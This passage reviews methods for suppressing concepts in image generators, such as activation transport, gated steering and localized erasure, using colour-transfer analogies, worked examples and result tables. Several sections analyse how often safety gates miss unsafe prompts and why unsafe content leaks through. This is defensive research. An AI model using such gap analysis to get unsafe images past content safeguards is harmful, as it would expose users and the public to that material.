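Their steering method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve by making each activation a smooth function of one number, which represents how far along the concept a picture is. On new noise samples, the curve left 46.7% of the variation in the displacements between stages unexplained, compared with 61.9% for the line. When they reused the same curve for FLUX.1-dev, a version that takes 50 steps, the figures were 48.1% and 54.4%.

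So the curve fits better, but it still leaves almost half the variation unexplained, and its advantage is smaller on FLUX.1-dev. It also bends only moderately. For hair curliness, one of the most curved concepts, a straight line accounted for about 75% of the variation along the fitted curve.

The benefit was clearer in the pictures. As Butt and colleagues increased the strength of the straight-line method, hair tended to stay straight and then suddenly become curly, while KANSteer produced wavy hair in between. The Fréchet inception distance between the steered pictures and those made by direct prompting was 47.9 with the straight-line method and 28.6 with KANSteer.

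A concept can leak when its activations follow a curve as it gets stronger, but a method adds the same shift to every picture's activations. Suppose two activations are (1, 0) when a concept is absent, (0.71, 0.71) when it is weak, and (0, 1) when it is strong. A shift fitted to strong examples adds 1 to the first activation and subtracts 1 from the second. It moves a strong example to (1, 0), but a weak one to (1.71, −0.29), which may produce an artefact. Half the shift brings the weak example as close as possible to (1, 0), but it still ends at (1.21, 0.21), with some of the concept left.

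But Butt and colleagues did not test suppression. None of their concepts was something to keep out of a picture. Changing straight hair to curly hair, for example, replaces one visible property with another. They also compared the curve with a single direction, not with separate maps for each activation. Linear-AcT would solve the three-point example, because each activation has only one target value and its map could send every source value there. The results are therefore stronger evidence against fixed shifts than against matching each activation separately.

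### The cost of matching more

Rodríguez and colleagues had only hundreds of samples, which was a good reason to use separate linear maps for AcT. They also found that most activations have a single peak, which supports this choice, although the figure they cite for this comes from a language model. But a single peak in each activation doesn't show how activations vary together. The two tilted ovals, for example, differ even though their marginals are single-peaked.

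A better defence is that later layers mix activations, so a difference in how activations combine can become a difference in a single activation. Suppose a unit in the next layer outputs the sum of the two features in the table when that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 2 or 0 with the concept and always 0 without it. AcT fits this layer after the previous one, so it can fit a slope and offset of 0, which removes the difference.

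Whether this removes the concept from the picture depends on the rest of the network. Many generators have residual connections, which carry earlier activations forward alongside each layer's output. A later unit could add the same two features again, and AcT would then need another map after that unit. On FLUX.1, AcT leaves the last blocks unchanged, so a difference that first appears there would remain. Rodríguez and colleagues leave joint distributions to future work, and their experiments don't show how often later maps remove differences that earlier maps leave.

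Matching combinations of activations directly requires many more parameters. The block that Butt and colleagues studied has 3,072 activations at each position. Fitting a separate line for each activation takes 6,144 parameters, while a linear map that can mix them takes about 9.4 million. Small samples also contain differences that have nothing to do with the concept. With 32 prompts on each side and one average per activation for each prompt, some direction in this space will almost always separate the two sides perfectly, even if the prompts are assigned at random. A flexible enough method could "correct" such a difference and damage the picture.

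Even separate lines can overfit. When Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences for the language model Qwen-7B, 100 steps reduced toxicity only mildly. Training for 10,000 steps harmed the model's general ability, which they attribute to overfitting. Training for 1,000 steps worked better.

On image models, richer maps have had mixed results. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested three maps: Linear-AcT, a linear map that mixes activations, and CAT's neural network without its safeguards for ordinary prompts. They used CLIP to measure how well pictures matched everyday captions. On Z-Image, a diffusion model, the score was 0.35 before any change, 0.08 with Linear-AcT, 0.25 with the mixing map and 0.34 with the neural network. On Infinity, which builds a picture by predicting it piece by piece, all three maps reduced the score from 0.33 to between 0.07 and 0.10.

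The Z-Image result suggests that a richer map can do less damage on a real generator. It does not show that Linear-AcT failed because the concept lay in combinations of activations, since the richer maps also differed in learning from paired examples. A direct test would fit two kinds of map to the same unpaired activations, one that transforms each activation separately and one that mixes them. It would then check whether the concepts that leak through the first kind are those that mainly change the correlations between activations.

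## Distortion when the proportions of content differ

Colour transfer can also fail when two pictures contain the same things in different amounts. Pitié and colleagues give the example of two landscapes where the target picture has more sky, so exact matching may put the excess sky colour on the ground.

Suppose the source picture is 60% sky and 40% ground, and the target is 30% sky and 70% ground. An exact match can leave only 30% of the pixels with sky colours, so half the sky pixels have to take ground colours. If the sky is brighter than the ground, rank matching recolours the darker half of the sky. If the two pictures are swapped, three sevenths of the ground pixels have to take sky colours. No transport map avoids this, because the proportions alone determine how many pixels must change.

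Matching fewer statistics doesn't solve the problem. If the sky has a brightness of 200 and the ground 50 in both pictures, nothing needs correcting, but the average brightness is 140 in the source and 95 in the target because the source has more sky. Reinhard's transfer, which matches the mean and variance, would darken the source's sky to 151 and its ground to 11.

Pitié and colleagues list several early remedies. An artist can mark matching areas in both pictures by hand, which is impractical for film. A program can compare the surroundings of each pixel, which takes a lot of computing. It can also sort colours into basic categories and keep each colour within its category, but this rules out many changes an artist might want.

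### Content that appears or disappears

Neural networks that match distributions can change a picture's content as well as its colours. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to convert one type of brain scan into another. One of them, CycleGAN, learns from unpaired pictures, and a second network checks whether its results look like the target pictures. Half of the source scans showed a tumour. The team trained a new network for each of eleven proportions of target scans with tumours, from 0% to 100%.

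They then converted 300 other scans and used a classifier to look for tumours. The more tumours the target set contained, the more the classifier found in CycleGAN's results. A network trained on healthy target scans removed tumours, and one trained only on target scans with tumours added them to healthy brains. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the sample pictures show both effects. A network trained on paired scans to minimise the error at each pixel, without matching distributions, changed the diagnosis least. It failed mainly when it was trained on scans without tumours and tested on scans with them.

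Training on healthy target scans in effect suppresses tumours, because the target distribution contains none and matching it removes them from the output. The corresponding artefact is tumours that matching adds to the output.

A mismatch can also change an object's size. *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) describes a network that turns horses into zebras. Horses filled 18% of the pixels in the training pictures and zebras 37%, because photographers had taken more close-ups of zebras. The network enlarged the animals to fill 31% of the picture, while CycleGAN kept them at 19%.

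### Relaxed transport

Ferradans and colleagues deal with unequal proportions by no longer requiring an exact match. Let Pᵢⱼ be the mass, or share of pixels, that source colour i sends to target colour j. In exact transport between equal numbers of points, every source point sends a mass of 1 and every target point receives a mass of 1. Relaxed transport replaces these equalities with limits:

k_X ≤ ∑ⱼPᵢⱼ ≤ K_X for every source point i

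k_Y ≤ ∑ᵢPᵢⱼ ≤ K_Y for every target point j

The total mass stays the same, and the program searches for the optimal plan within the limits. A source point that sends mass to several target points takes the weighted average of their colours.

In the landscape example, ten points can represent each picture: six sky and four ground points in the source, and three sky and seven ground points in the target. If every source point sends exactly 1 unit of mass and every target point must receive between 0.5 and 2, the three target sky points can receive all the mass from the six source sky points, so no sky has to take a ground colour. The seven target ground points share the remaining mass of 4, or about 0.57 each.

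The result no longer has the target's proportions, since it is still 60% sky. It may also lose variety. With loose limits, many source colours move to the same few target colours closest to them. In a test on synthetic pictures with limits of 0.1 and 8, Ferradans and colleagues found that many reds became a few browns, and a textured area turned flat. A small penalty on moving similar colours differently restored some variety, but a large one left the picture with a single dominant colour.

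Fukunaga and Kasai (2021), in *Fast block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe algorithm for semi-relaxed optimal transport*, fix the masses on one side and charge for deviations on the other. Their penalty is the sum of the squared deviations divided by 2λ, so a larger λ makes deviations cheaper. Suppose both landscapes have one sky colour and one ground colour, a distance d apart, and the source masses are fixed. If a share x of the picture changes from sky to ground, the total cost is

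d²x + (0.3 − x)²/λ

The minimum is at x = 0.3 − λd²/2, or at zero if this is negative. When λ is close to zero, nearly the full 30% changes colour, as in exact transport. Once λd² reaches 0.6, none of it does. The penalty therefore allows small corrections between similar colours but prevents large ones, such as turning sky into ground.

### Suppressing a class by relaxed transport

Suppression changes the proportions of content on purpose. If a generator makes ten classes of picture equally often and must stop making ships, the other nine classes have to take over the ships' 10%. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2026) applies relaxed transport to this problem in generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step.

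The training loss depends on how close a generated picture is to the average ship, as measured by a network that extracts visual features. Within a set margin, the loss rises as the picture gets closer to that average. Outside the margin, the loss is the squared difference from the picture the original model made from the same noise. A KL penalty discourages changes to the overall distribution, especially pictures the original model would rarely make. Because this penalty is finite, the ships' share can still fall, and the penalty directs the freed probability towards the other classes instead of towards pictures of noise.

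Choi and colleagues suppressed cars, frogs and ships, one at a time, in two generators trained on small pictures. The table gives averages over the three classes. Distance to real pictures is the Fréchet inception distance for the remaining classes. SalUn is an earlier method they adapted for comparison.

| Generator | Method | Fall in suppressed pictures | Distance to real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
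| CTM | none | – | 4.64 |
| CTM | SalUn | 60.8% | 42.02 |
| CTM | relaxed transport | 85.5% | 6.96 |
| MeanFlow | none | – | 8.01 |
| MeanFlow | SalUn | 75.8% | 32.72 |
| MeanFlow | relaxed transport | 92.4% | 19.53 |

On average, relaxed transport did better on both measures, although about 15% of the suppressed pictures remained on CTM. For ships on MeanFlow, it suppressed more than SalUn but did more damage to the other classes, with a distance of 21.31 against 15.32.

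Suppressing ships on CTM worked best with a margin of 0.34. At 0.30 or below, traces of ships remained, and at 0.40 or above, neighbouring classes deteriorated. The generator takes no text prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would treat a prompt unrelated to ships.

### Maps applied to harmless prompts

Activation methods have a different mismatch, between the prompts used for fitting and those in actual use. AcT fits its maps to move activations from prompts that contain the suppressed concept, but most prompts that people write do not contain it. The comparison with the landscapes is only an analogy, because the mismatch there is between the proportions of content in the source and target. The analogy suggests that a map fitted only to prompts with the concept will damage other pictures, which experiments can test.

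In the four-number example, the map 0.25u + 0.5 also shrinks the harmless values {1, 1.5, 2, 2.5}, which already match the target. If one prompt in a hundred contains the concept, the map corrects those rare prompts but makes the overall match much worse. The average over all prompts falls from 1.78, very close to the target's 1.75, to 0.95.

The transport support rule that Rodríguez and colleagues use partly helps. It leaves the harmless values 1 and 1.5 unchanged, because they lie below the concept's range of 2 to 8. But the rule still changes 2 to 1 and 2.5 to 1.125. No rule based on this activation alone could treat every value of 2 correctly, because 2 is equally common in both sets. If one prompt in a hundred contains the concept, 99% of the values of 2 come from harmless prompts.

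Suppressing several concepts at once can increase the damage. When *ActErase* (2026) extended its activation method from nudity alone to several concepts, the model almost stopped drawing human figures. The paper suggests that each added concept makes the method change more activations. Tests can easily miss such harm. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that earlier evaluations checked only the suppressed concept, for example by testing whether a model could still draw cars after "car" was erased.

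### Conditioned Activation Transport

A gate limits this harm by applying a map only when the network's activations suggest that the suppressed concept is present. In CAT, Chrabąszcz and colleagues add a gate to each layer that they change. With z for the activations at one position in the picture, z̄ for their average over all positions, T for the map and α for its strength, the new activations are

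z + α·C(z̄)·(T(z̄) − z̄)

The gate C is either 0, which leaves the layer's activations unchanged, or 1, which applies the same shift at every position.

To fit the maps and gates, the team used a language model to write 2,300 pairs of prompts, 100 for each of 23 kinds of unsafe content. The prompts in each pair describe similar scenes. For example, one prompt describes a cyclist patching a flat tyre, and the other describes bullies slashing the tyres of another student's bicycle. This pairing helps separate the unsafe content from the rest of the scene.

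One version of the gate uses the Mahalanobis distance from the average unsafe activation μ:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ)

S is the covariance matrix of the unsafe activations. The distance measures how unusual a point is, given how the activations vary together. Suppose two activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 on unsafe prompts. A point one unit above average in both has D² = 1.05, while a point one unit above in the first and one unit below in the second has D² = 20. A box that limits each activation separately treats these two points alike. The gate opens when D² is below a threshold that covers, for example, 95% of the unsafe training examples, so it would miss the other 5% by design. Because there may be too few examples to estimate S reliably, the team adds a constant to each variance in S before inverting it.

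CAT can also train the map itself to leave harmless activations unchanged. If z_u and z_s are the activations from the unsafe and safe prompts of a pair, training minimises

‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖

The second term, an identity penalty, cannot help when the same activations occur with and without the concept. In the four-number example, the first term would send 2 to 1, while the second would keep it at 2. A map that takes many activations as input at once is more likely to distinguish the two cases.

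### Results with and without a gate

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested CAT on Z-Image and Infinity, using the tenth of the pairs held out from training. They used ShieldGemma, an automated judge, to identify unsafe pictures among those made from the unsafe prompts. The paper calls the share of these pictures judged unsafe the attack success rate, although the prompts describe the unsafe content openly. They used CLIP to measure how well other pictures matched harmless everyday captions. The table gives the settings that the paper presents as best for each method.

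| Method | Z-Image: unsafe | Z-Image: CLIP | Infinity: unsafe | Infinity: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Mean shift | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear-AcT | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT without identity penalty | 9.1% | 0.34 | 11.3% | 0.25 |
| CAT with identity penalty | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Linear-AcT left the fewest unsafe pictures but badly damaged the harmless ones. CAT with the identity penalty kept the CLIP score close to the original on both models. On Z-Image, though, it left 16 unsafe pictures out of about 230, while a simple mean shift left 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

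The Z-Image result also doesn't show that the gate works, because that setting had no gate. An even better setting in the detailed results, CAT at full strength with neither a gate nor an identity penalty, left 1.7% of the pictures unsafe with the same CLIP score of 0.33. The Mahalanobis gate apparently never opened on Z-Image. With that gate, 34.8% of the pictures were unsafe in all 28 combinations of map and strength, and the scores for each kind of unsafe content were also identical across combinations.

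Gating made a clear difference on Infinity. The next table compares the maps at full strength under three conditions, with no gate, a box gate around the unsafe activations, and the Mahalanobis gate. The box gate opens only if every activation is within its limits. Each cell gives the share of unsafe pictures, followed by the CLIP score for harmless captions.

| Map on Infinity | No gate | Box | Mahalanobis |
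|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 7.0%, 0.22 | 23.0%, 0.29 | 17.8%, 0.28 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.0%, 0.08 | 13.5%, 0.25 | 1.3%, 0.14 |
| CAT without identity penalty | 2.6%, 0.08 | 22.6%, 0.27 | 11.3%, 0.25 |
| CAT with identity penalty | 0.0%, 0.08 | 4.8%, 0.30 | 15.7%, 0.28 |

Every gate improved the harmless pictures and let more unsafe ones through. If a gate misses a share m of the unsafe prompts, a share p of those would produce unsafe pictures without suppression, and the map leaves a share r on the rest, then the leakage is

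mp + (1 − m)r

For Linear-AcT on Infinity, p is 31.7% and r is zero, so leakage of 13.5% implies that the box missed about 43% of the unsafe prompts. This is a rough estimate because each layer has its own gate, and some may open while others stay shut. A box misses many cases partly because it tests many activations. If each of 1,000 independent activations were within its limits 99.9% of the time, all would be within their limits at once only 37% of the time.

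CAT's best result on Infinity, 4.8% of pictures unsafe with a CLIP score of 0.32, used the box and an identity penalty with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.25 or 0.75, the box left at least 21% of the pictures unsafe at every strength. The best setting was chosen from the same results that are reported, so the 4.8% may partly reflect luck. Some rows in the detailed tables also appear under two different settings, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

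Another gate compares an activation's distances to the average safe and average unsafe activations. With this gate, Linear-AcT at full strength on Z-Image still left 33.5% of the pictures unsafe, and the CLIP score for harmless captions was 0.07, as low as without a gate. If these figures are correct, the gate applied Linear-AcT to harmless prompts but not to unsafe ones.

The everyday captions are an easy test of whether a gate damages safe images, because most have little in common with unsafe scenes. The safe prompts in the pairs would be a harder test, since a gate that leaves a picture of a cat unchanged may still distort one of a cyclist repairing a tyre. The paper gives no quality scores for those prompts.

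### Soft gates

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues published in December 2025, replaces the on-or-off gate with a number h between 0 and 1. h works like AcT's strength setting, except that it depends on the activation at each position. Intermediate values of h therefore let part of the concept through and slightly alter harmless pictures.

A logistic classifier in each layer computes h. It learns to separate prompts with the concept from a control set of prompts that the method should leave alone. The control set can differ from the target set used to fit the map, which matters when the target is narrow. For example, if a language model should refuse to discuss bananas, the target set consists of refusals, but the control set should contain ordinary sentences on other subjects. In one such test, a mean shift without a gate turned the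 opening of a story about an old man into programming instructions, while the story continued with DSAS.

DSAS can also improve suppression. Its gate spares harmless text, so a stronger map can be used for the same amount of damage. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues limited how much each method could harm a language model's general ability, then compared toxicity. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS left 6.5% of the text toxic without DSAS and 2.3% with it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the improvement was smaller, from 15.6% to 12.8%.

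The evidence for images is more limited. The experiment aimed to blur pictures of six harmless concepts, including bananas and elephants, while leaving other pictures sharp. For each concept, a mean shift and its gates were fitted with 32 prompts in each of the three sets and tested on 16 prompts with the concept and 16 without. The plain shift blurred both groups about equally. With DSAS, pictures of the concept became much blurrier, and the others changed less. This shows that the gate can separate the two kinds of prompt, but blurring a picture is easier than replacing the concept in it with something plausible.

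Other soft gates differ mainly in where they detect the concept. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) estimates its presence from the prompt's embedding and scales the removal accordingly. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) also uses features of the prompt, to decide whether to switch on a small set of added weights. *GRACE* measures how much of a layer's average activation lies along K directions associated with the concept. Its threshold for a layer with C features is √(K/C), roughly the share expected for a random activation, plus a margin. With 4 directions and 400 features, the random share is 0.1. The gate is half open at the threshold and 88% open when the measured share is 0.05 higher.

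A gate that uses only the prompt can be triggered by a word whose object never appears in the picture. *DSS* (2026) gives examples where sensitive words open such a gate even though the generated picture is harmless. Cross-attention features from the middle of the network matched the pictures better, because they combine the prompt with the image as it forms.

Even an accurate gate may not locate the concept within the picture. DSAS computes a separate strength for each position, but it trains its classifiers on averages over the whole picture because individual positions have no labels. In the blurring test, it sometimes concentrated the blur on a banana, but it usually blurred the rest of the scene as well.

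## Artefacts in parts of the image

A colour map can cause artefacts in one part of an image and not in another. It gives all pixels of the same colour the same new colour, wherever they are, so the damage to a region depends on the colours it contains.

### Amplified noise

A map t multiplies small differences near brightness u by its slope there, t′(u). Pitié and colleagues describe this in terms of variance, noting that the map aI + b multiplies the variance of a picture I by a². A slope of 4 therefore raises the standard deviation of noise from 1 to 4. This noise can be hard to see in leaves or gravel, but it makes a clear sky look grainy.

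Rank matching often has its steepest slopes in flat areas. Differentiating G(t(u)) = F(u) gives

t′(u) = f(u)/g(t(u))

A flat area contains many pixels of nearly the same brightness, which makes f large. Suppose the sky is the brightest 40% of both pictures but spans 10 grey levels in the source and 40 in the target. Then f is 0.04, g is 0.01, and the slope f/g is 4. Histogram equalisation over 256 levels would give the same sky a slope of about 10.

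Pitié and colleagues show the effect on two consecutive frames of an old film with severe flicker. The map between the frames was so steep that it visibly increased the noise. They recommend matching from the picture with the wider range of colours to the one with the narrower range, which keeps slopes low. But a low slope weakens texture, so at a slope of 0.25, a contrast of 8 levels shrinks to 2. In *Removing artefacts from color and contrast modifications*, Rabin, Delon and Gousseau list this loss of detail among the common defects, along with noise, inconsistent colours and the square blocks that JPEG compression leaves.

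### Two classical repairs

Pitié and colleagues reduce the grain in a second stage, called regraining. From the original picture I and the recoloured picture t(I), it computes a repaired picture J that minimises

∬ φ‖∇J − ∇I‖² + ψ‖J − t(I)‖² dx dy

The gradient ∇ measures how much a picture changes from one pixel to the next. The first term keeps the original's gradients and the second keeps the new colours. Their weights, φ and ψ, vary across the picture. Where the original changes by 1 level per pixel, φ is 2.73 and ψ is 0.2, so the original's gradients dominate. At an edge with a change of 20 levels and a map slope of 4, φ is 0.15 and ψ is 0.4, so the result can take on more of the new contrast.

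A ripple in brightness shows what this does. Suppose the ripple has height 1 in the original and height 4 after recolouring, and both weights keep their flat-area values. Setting the derivative to zero gives a repaired height of

(φk² + 4ψ)/(φk² + ψ)

where k² is larger for finer ripples. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel along a row has k² = 4, and its height falls to 1.05. A ripple 100 pixels long has k² of about 0.004 and keeps a height of 3.85. Regraining thus removes the grain but preserves broad changes in colour. Pitié and colleagues also rely on it to handle differences in content, but by this calculation it would do little for a large area of ground that has taken the colour of the sky.

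Rabin and colleagues smooth the correction instead of the picture. If u is the original and T(u) the recoloured version, the correction at each pixel is T(u) − u. Their filter replaces it with a weighted average of the corrections at nearby pixels, then adds the result back to u. The weight of pixel y in the average for pixel x is

exp(−‖u(x) − u(y)‖²/σ²)

with σ set to 10 levels. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) Take two neighbouring sky pixels with values 100 and 101, which a map of slope 4 sends to 100 and 104. Their corrections are 0 and 3, and the filter changes both to about 1.5. The repaired values are 101.5 and 102.5, so the difference between them is back to 1 level. A roof pixel with value 150 has almost no weight in this average, which prevents the sky's correction from spreading to the roof. The filter can also restore texture that a low slope has flattened, because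 it adds the smoothed correction to the original with all its detail. Rabin and colleagues repeat the filter at each pixel until the correction there changes by less than 1 level.

Both repairs require an original picture whose fine structure is worth keeping. Colour grading usually starts with such a picture, because only the colours are wrong. Neither repair can recover detail that the original lacks. In an example from Pitié and colleagues, an overexposed sky above a golf course stayed blank after the correction.

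### One correction at every position

Each activation in an image generator also has a position in the image. AcT fits its maps to activations averaged over all patches, then applies them to each patch. The slope of each map multiplies the differences between patches, much as the slope of a colour map multiplies differences between pixels.

Averages vary less than individual patches, so a slope that fits the averages can be far too steep for the patches. Suppose an activation's averages range from −1 to 1 over the source prompts and from −4 to 4 over the target prompts, which gives a slope of 4. Its values at individual patches within one picture might range from −10 to 10, and the map would stretch them to between −40 and 40. AcT's transport support rule would prevent this by changing only values between −1 and 1, but a patch at 0.9 would then move to 3.6 while its neighbour stayed at 1.1.

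CAT, the gated method of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, avoids this amplification because it adds the same shift to every patch. However, a shift meant for a small object also reaches the background. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that working with averages may miss unsafe content in one part of a picture. In their samples from earlier methods, a mean shift left a swastika in the middle of a spiderweb tattoo, while Linear-AcT distorted the whole tattoo into an abstract shape. For a prompt about a gunshot wound, Linear-AcT produced unrelated identification photos of men.

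They also tested CAT on the text and image parts of each generator separately. The table gives the share of pictures that their automated judge labelled unsafe.

| Where CAT acted | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| Text part | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Image part | 35.7% | 33.0% |
| Both parts | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Shifting only the image activations did not reduce unsafe content on either model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues attribute this to the text, which still steers the image towards unsafe content. The shared shift may also be a poor way to remove something from one area, but the test can't separate these explanations. They conclude that shifting both text and image activations works best, although on Z-Image shifting only the text activations left fewer unsafe images, with nearly the same CLIP score for harmless captions (0.32 against 0.33).

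Most measurements of damage from activation methods cover the whole picture. Maiorca's similarity scores, for example, don't show whether the object, the background or the composition changed. Varying the strength by position might reduce the damage, but the DSAS gates that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested on bananas usually blurred the surroundings too. Chrabąszcz and colleagues warn that such soft scaling can introduce artefacts, though their comparisons do not include DSAS.

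### Unwanted content in style transfer

Researchers have studied unwanted content in particular regions most closely in style transfer, where content from the style picture can leak into the new one. This content leakage is different from what ArtFlow calls "content leak", which is a loss of detail. Only-Style, by Aravanis and colleagues, builds on StyleAligned, in which the patches of the new picture attend to those of the style picture as well as to each other. This sharing transfers brushwork and colours, but can also transfer parts of the style picture's subject.

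Only-Style uses cross-attention to find the patches that show the style picture's subject, such as a car. It then multiplies the keys of those patches by a number α between 0 and 1, which brings their attention scores closer to zero. Suppose that, for one patch of the new picture, one car patch has a score of 4 and nine other patches have scores of 0. After the softmax, the car patch receives 86% of the attention. With α = 0.5 its share falls to 45%, and with α = 0 it falls to 10%, the same as each of the others. The car can still contribute to the overall style without dominating any one place.

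Only-Style chooses α by binary search. At each step, it generates the new picture halfway and checks each patch for leakage. The search finds the largest α at which no patch leaks, to a precision of about 0.03. This requires generating four half-finished pictures and one complete one, which takes about a minute and a half, compared with half a minute for a single picture.

Aravanis and colleagues tested the method on 100 styles. They used CLIP to measure how closely each new picture matched the name of the subject in the style picture, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether that subject appeared in the new picture. They compared the method with InstantStyle, which subtracts a description of the subject from the style picture's features.

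| Method | CLIP similarity to the unwanted subject | LLaVA found no unwanted subject |
|---|---|---|
| No style picture | 0.210 | 83.3% |
| StyleAligned | 0.231 | 58.3% |
| InstantStyle | 0.220 | 79.3% |
| Fixed α of 0.5 | 0.214 | 82.3% |
| Only-Style | 0.215 | 83.0% |

LLaVA flagged the subject in 16.7% of pictures made with no style picture, so this is roughly the rate of false alarms and coincidences. Only-Style's rate was within half a percentage point of this. A fixed α of 0.5 did almost as well, so the search removes little additional leakage. It helps preserve style, because a fixed value also weakens the style in pictures that would not have leaked. Aravanis and colleagues measured closer agreement in style with the search, but they note that this measure also gives higher scores to leaked content.

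A different approach removes the unwanted content from the style picture's features before they enter the generator. In *Less is More*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the style picture's feature vector, element by element, by a feature vector for the name of its content. They sort the products into two clusters and zero the elements of the picture's vector that fall in the cluster with the higher mean. The products add up to the similarity between the two vectors, so this removes the elements that contribute most to it.

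For example, let the image features be (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and the text features (0.9, 0.1, −0.4). Their element-wise products are 0.72, 0.05 and −0.12. Masking sets the first element, which has the largest product, to zero, giving (0, 0.5, 0.3). InstantStyle subtracts the text features from the image features, giving (−0.1, 0.4, 0.7), which also changes the two elements that were only weakly related to the content.

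| | Masking | Subtraction (InstantStyle) |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage score (lower is better) | 0.478 | 0.596 |
| Pictures matching the prompt rather than the unwanted content | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Style score (higher is better) | 0.273 | 0.290 |
| Preferred by people, among seven methods | 36.7% | 8.3% |

Masking leaked less and followed the prompt better, but it scored slightly lower on style. On a second benchmark, with features from another style encoder, masking instead gave pictures closer to the style picture (0.657 against 0.575) but slightly further from the prompt (0.265 against 0.275). People preferred masking in both tests, which is the most consistent evidence for it. The vector describes the whole style picture but doesn't record where things are, so masking can remove a car from the description but can't control which part of the new picture changes.

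### Confining suppression to a region

Gated low-rank adaptation (GLoCE), introduced in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025), acts on regions of the image. It adds a small module to layers of the generator, and the module corrects each position separately. The original weights stay unchanged, so GLoCE is an activation method despite the paper's title. The module's settings come from activations at individual positions, whereas the classifiers in DSAS learn from averages over the picture. These activations are collected while the model generates a few pictures of the suppressed concept, an anchor and similar concepts to keep.

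Let X be the vector of activations at one position, and let μₛ and μₐ be the average vectors for the suppressed concept and the anchor. The columns of Vₛ and Vₐ are the main directions in which each concept's vectors vary. At the usual strength, the replacement for X is

μₐ + VₐVₐᵀ(I − VₛVₛᵀ)(X − μₛ)

where I is the identity matrix. The formula subtracts the concept's average and removes its main directions. It then keeps only what lies along the anchor's main directions and adds the anchor's average. For celebrities, Lee, Lim and Chun use 16 directions for the suppressed person and two for the anchor, so the replacement varies little from one position to another.

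A gate determines where this replacement applies. It subtracts the average for a broader category, such as "a celebrity", then measures how much of the remainder lies along a direction typical of the suppressed person. Its threshold is above the average of the strongest responses in each picture of similar celebrities who should stay. Using the strongest response makes sense because a face fills only a small part of the picture. The gate rises so steeply at the threshold that it is almost either off or on. Maps on the project page for GLoCE show the gate opening over the suppressed person's part of the picture in several layers and denoising steps.

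Lee, Lim and Chun measured damage in the rest of the picture by suppressing one celebrity and then generating pictures of that celebrity with another. They selected prompts for which a face detector recognised the faces with a score above 0.99 before suppression. When they suppressed Anne Hathaway, the detector still recognised the other person in 96.7% of pictures with GLoCE, 64.0% with UCE and 4.7% with one version of ESD. The next table gives the results after suppressing 50 celebrities. MACE extends UCE with small sets of added weights, and ESD-x and ESD-u are versions of ESD that train different layers. The last column comes from a separate test in which the kept celebrities appeared without a suppressed one.

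| Method | Suppressed person recognised | Kept person recognised, same picture | Kept person recognised, separate picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.7% | 34.4% |
| MACE | 9.5% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| GLoCE | 1.2% | 95.2% | 88.4% |

The unmodified model scored 90.9% in the separate test, so the last two columns have different ceilings. Even so, ESD-u and UCE did clearly worse when both people were in the picture, and tests on separate pictures would miss this damage.

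Removing the gate from GLoCE lowered recognition of the kept person from 95.2% to 74.8%, while recognition of the suppressed person fell only from 1.2% to 0.7%. This is direct evidence that applying a correction at every position harms other parts of the picture. A stricter gate preserved the kept person in 97.8% of pictures but left the suppressed person recognisable in 6.5%. The detector checks only faces, so it would miss a change in the lighting or background, or a costume that still identifies the suppressed person. Missing a costume matters more for cartoon characters, which people may recognise by their clothes or outline.

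A gate can also affect similar content that should stay. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that suppressing one concept can weaken closely related ones, and adds a step to stabilise them. This is a particular risk for concepts that differ only slightly, such as dog breeds.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) uses "localized" in another sense, to mean that the edit is confined to the first block of the text encoder. The method, HiRM, trains this block so that, for prompts with the suppressed concept, the output of the encoder's last block moves towards random vectors or towards the output for a broader category, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

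The distance between the edited block and the block that supplies the loss is deliberate. When Lee, Kim and Hwang pushed the first block's output towards random vectors, nudity on a set of unsafe prompts fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score for everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute the damage to early features that many concepts share. In a separate test with HiRM, the score fell only from 0.315 to 0.304 with random vectors and to 0.306 with a related meaning. On a benchmark of styles and objects, the version that uses broader categories suppressed 96.2% of both, while a classifier still recognised 92.7% of the other styles and 97.8% of the other objects.

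These scores measure images generated from other prompts, so they don't show what happens to the rest of an image when its prompt names the suppressed concept. HiRM cannot confine the change to one region of an image, because the text encoder works on tokens and has no image positions. Its training also shifts the representation of every token in a prompt, including those that describe the surroundings. Lee, Kim and Hwang acknowledge that this may suppress information unrelated to the concept.

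### Why the original can't guide the repair

The original image for regraining or for Rabin and colleagues' filter can be the picture that the unmodified generator makes from the same prompt and starting noise. This picture is a sensible guide when the prompt is harmless, but if the prompt includes the suppressed concept, the picture contains it too, and restoring the picture's fine structure can bring back the concept's outline.

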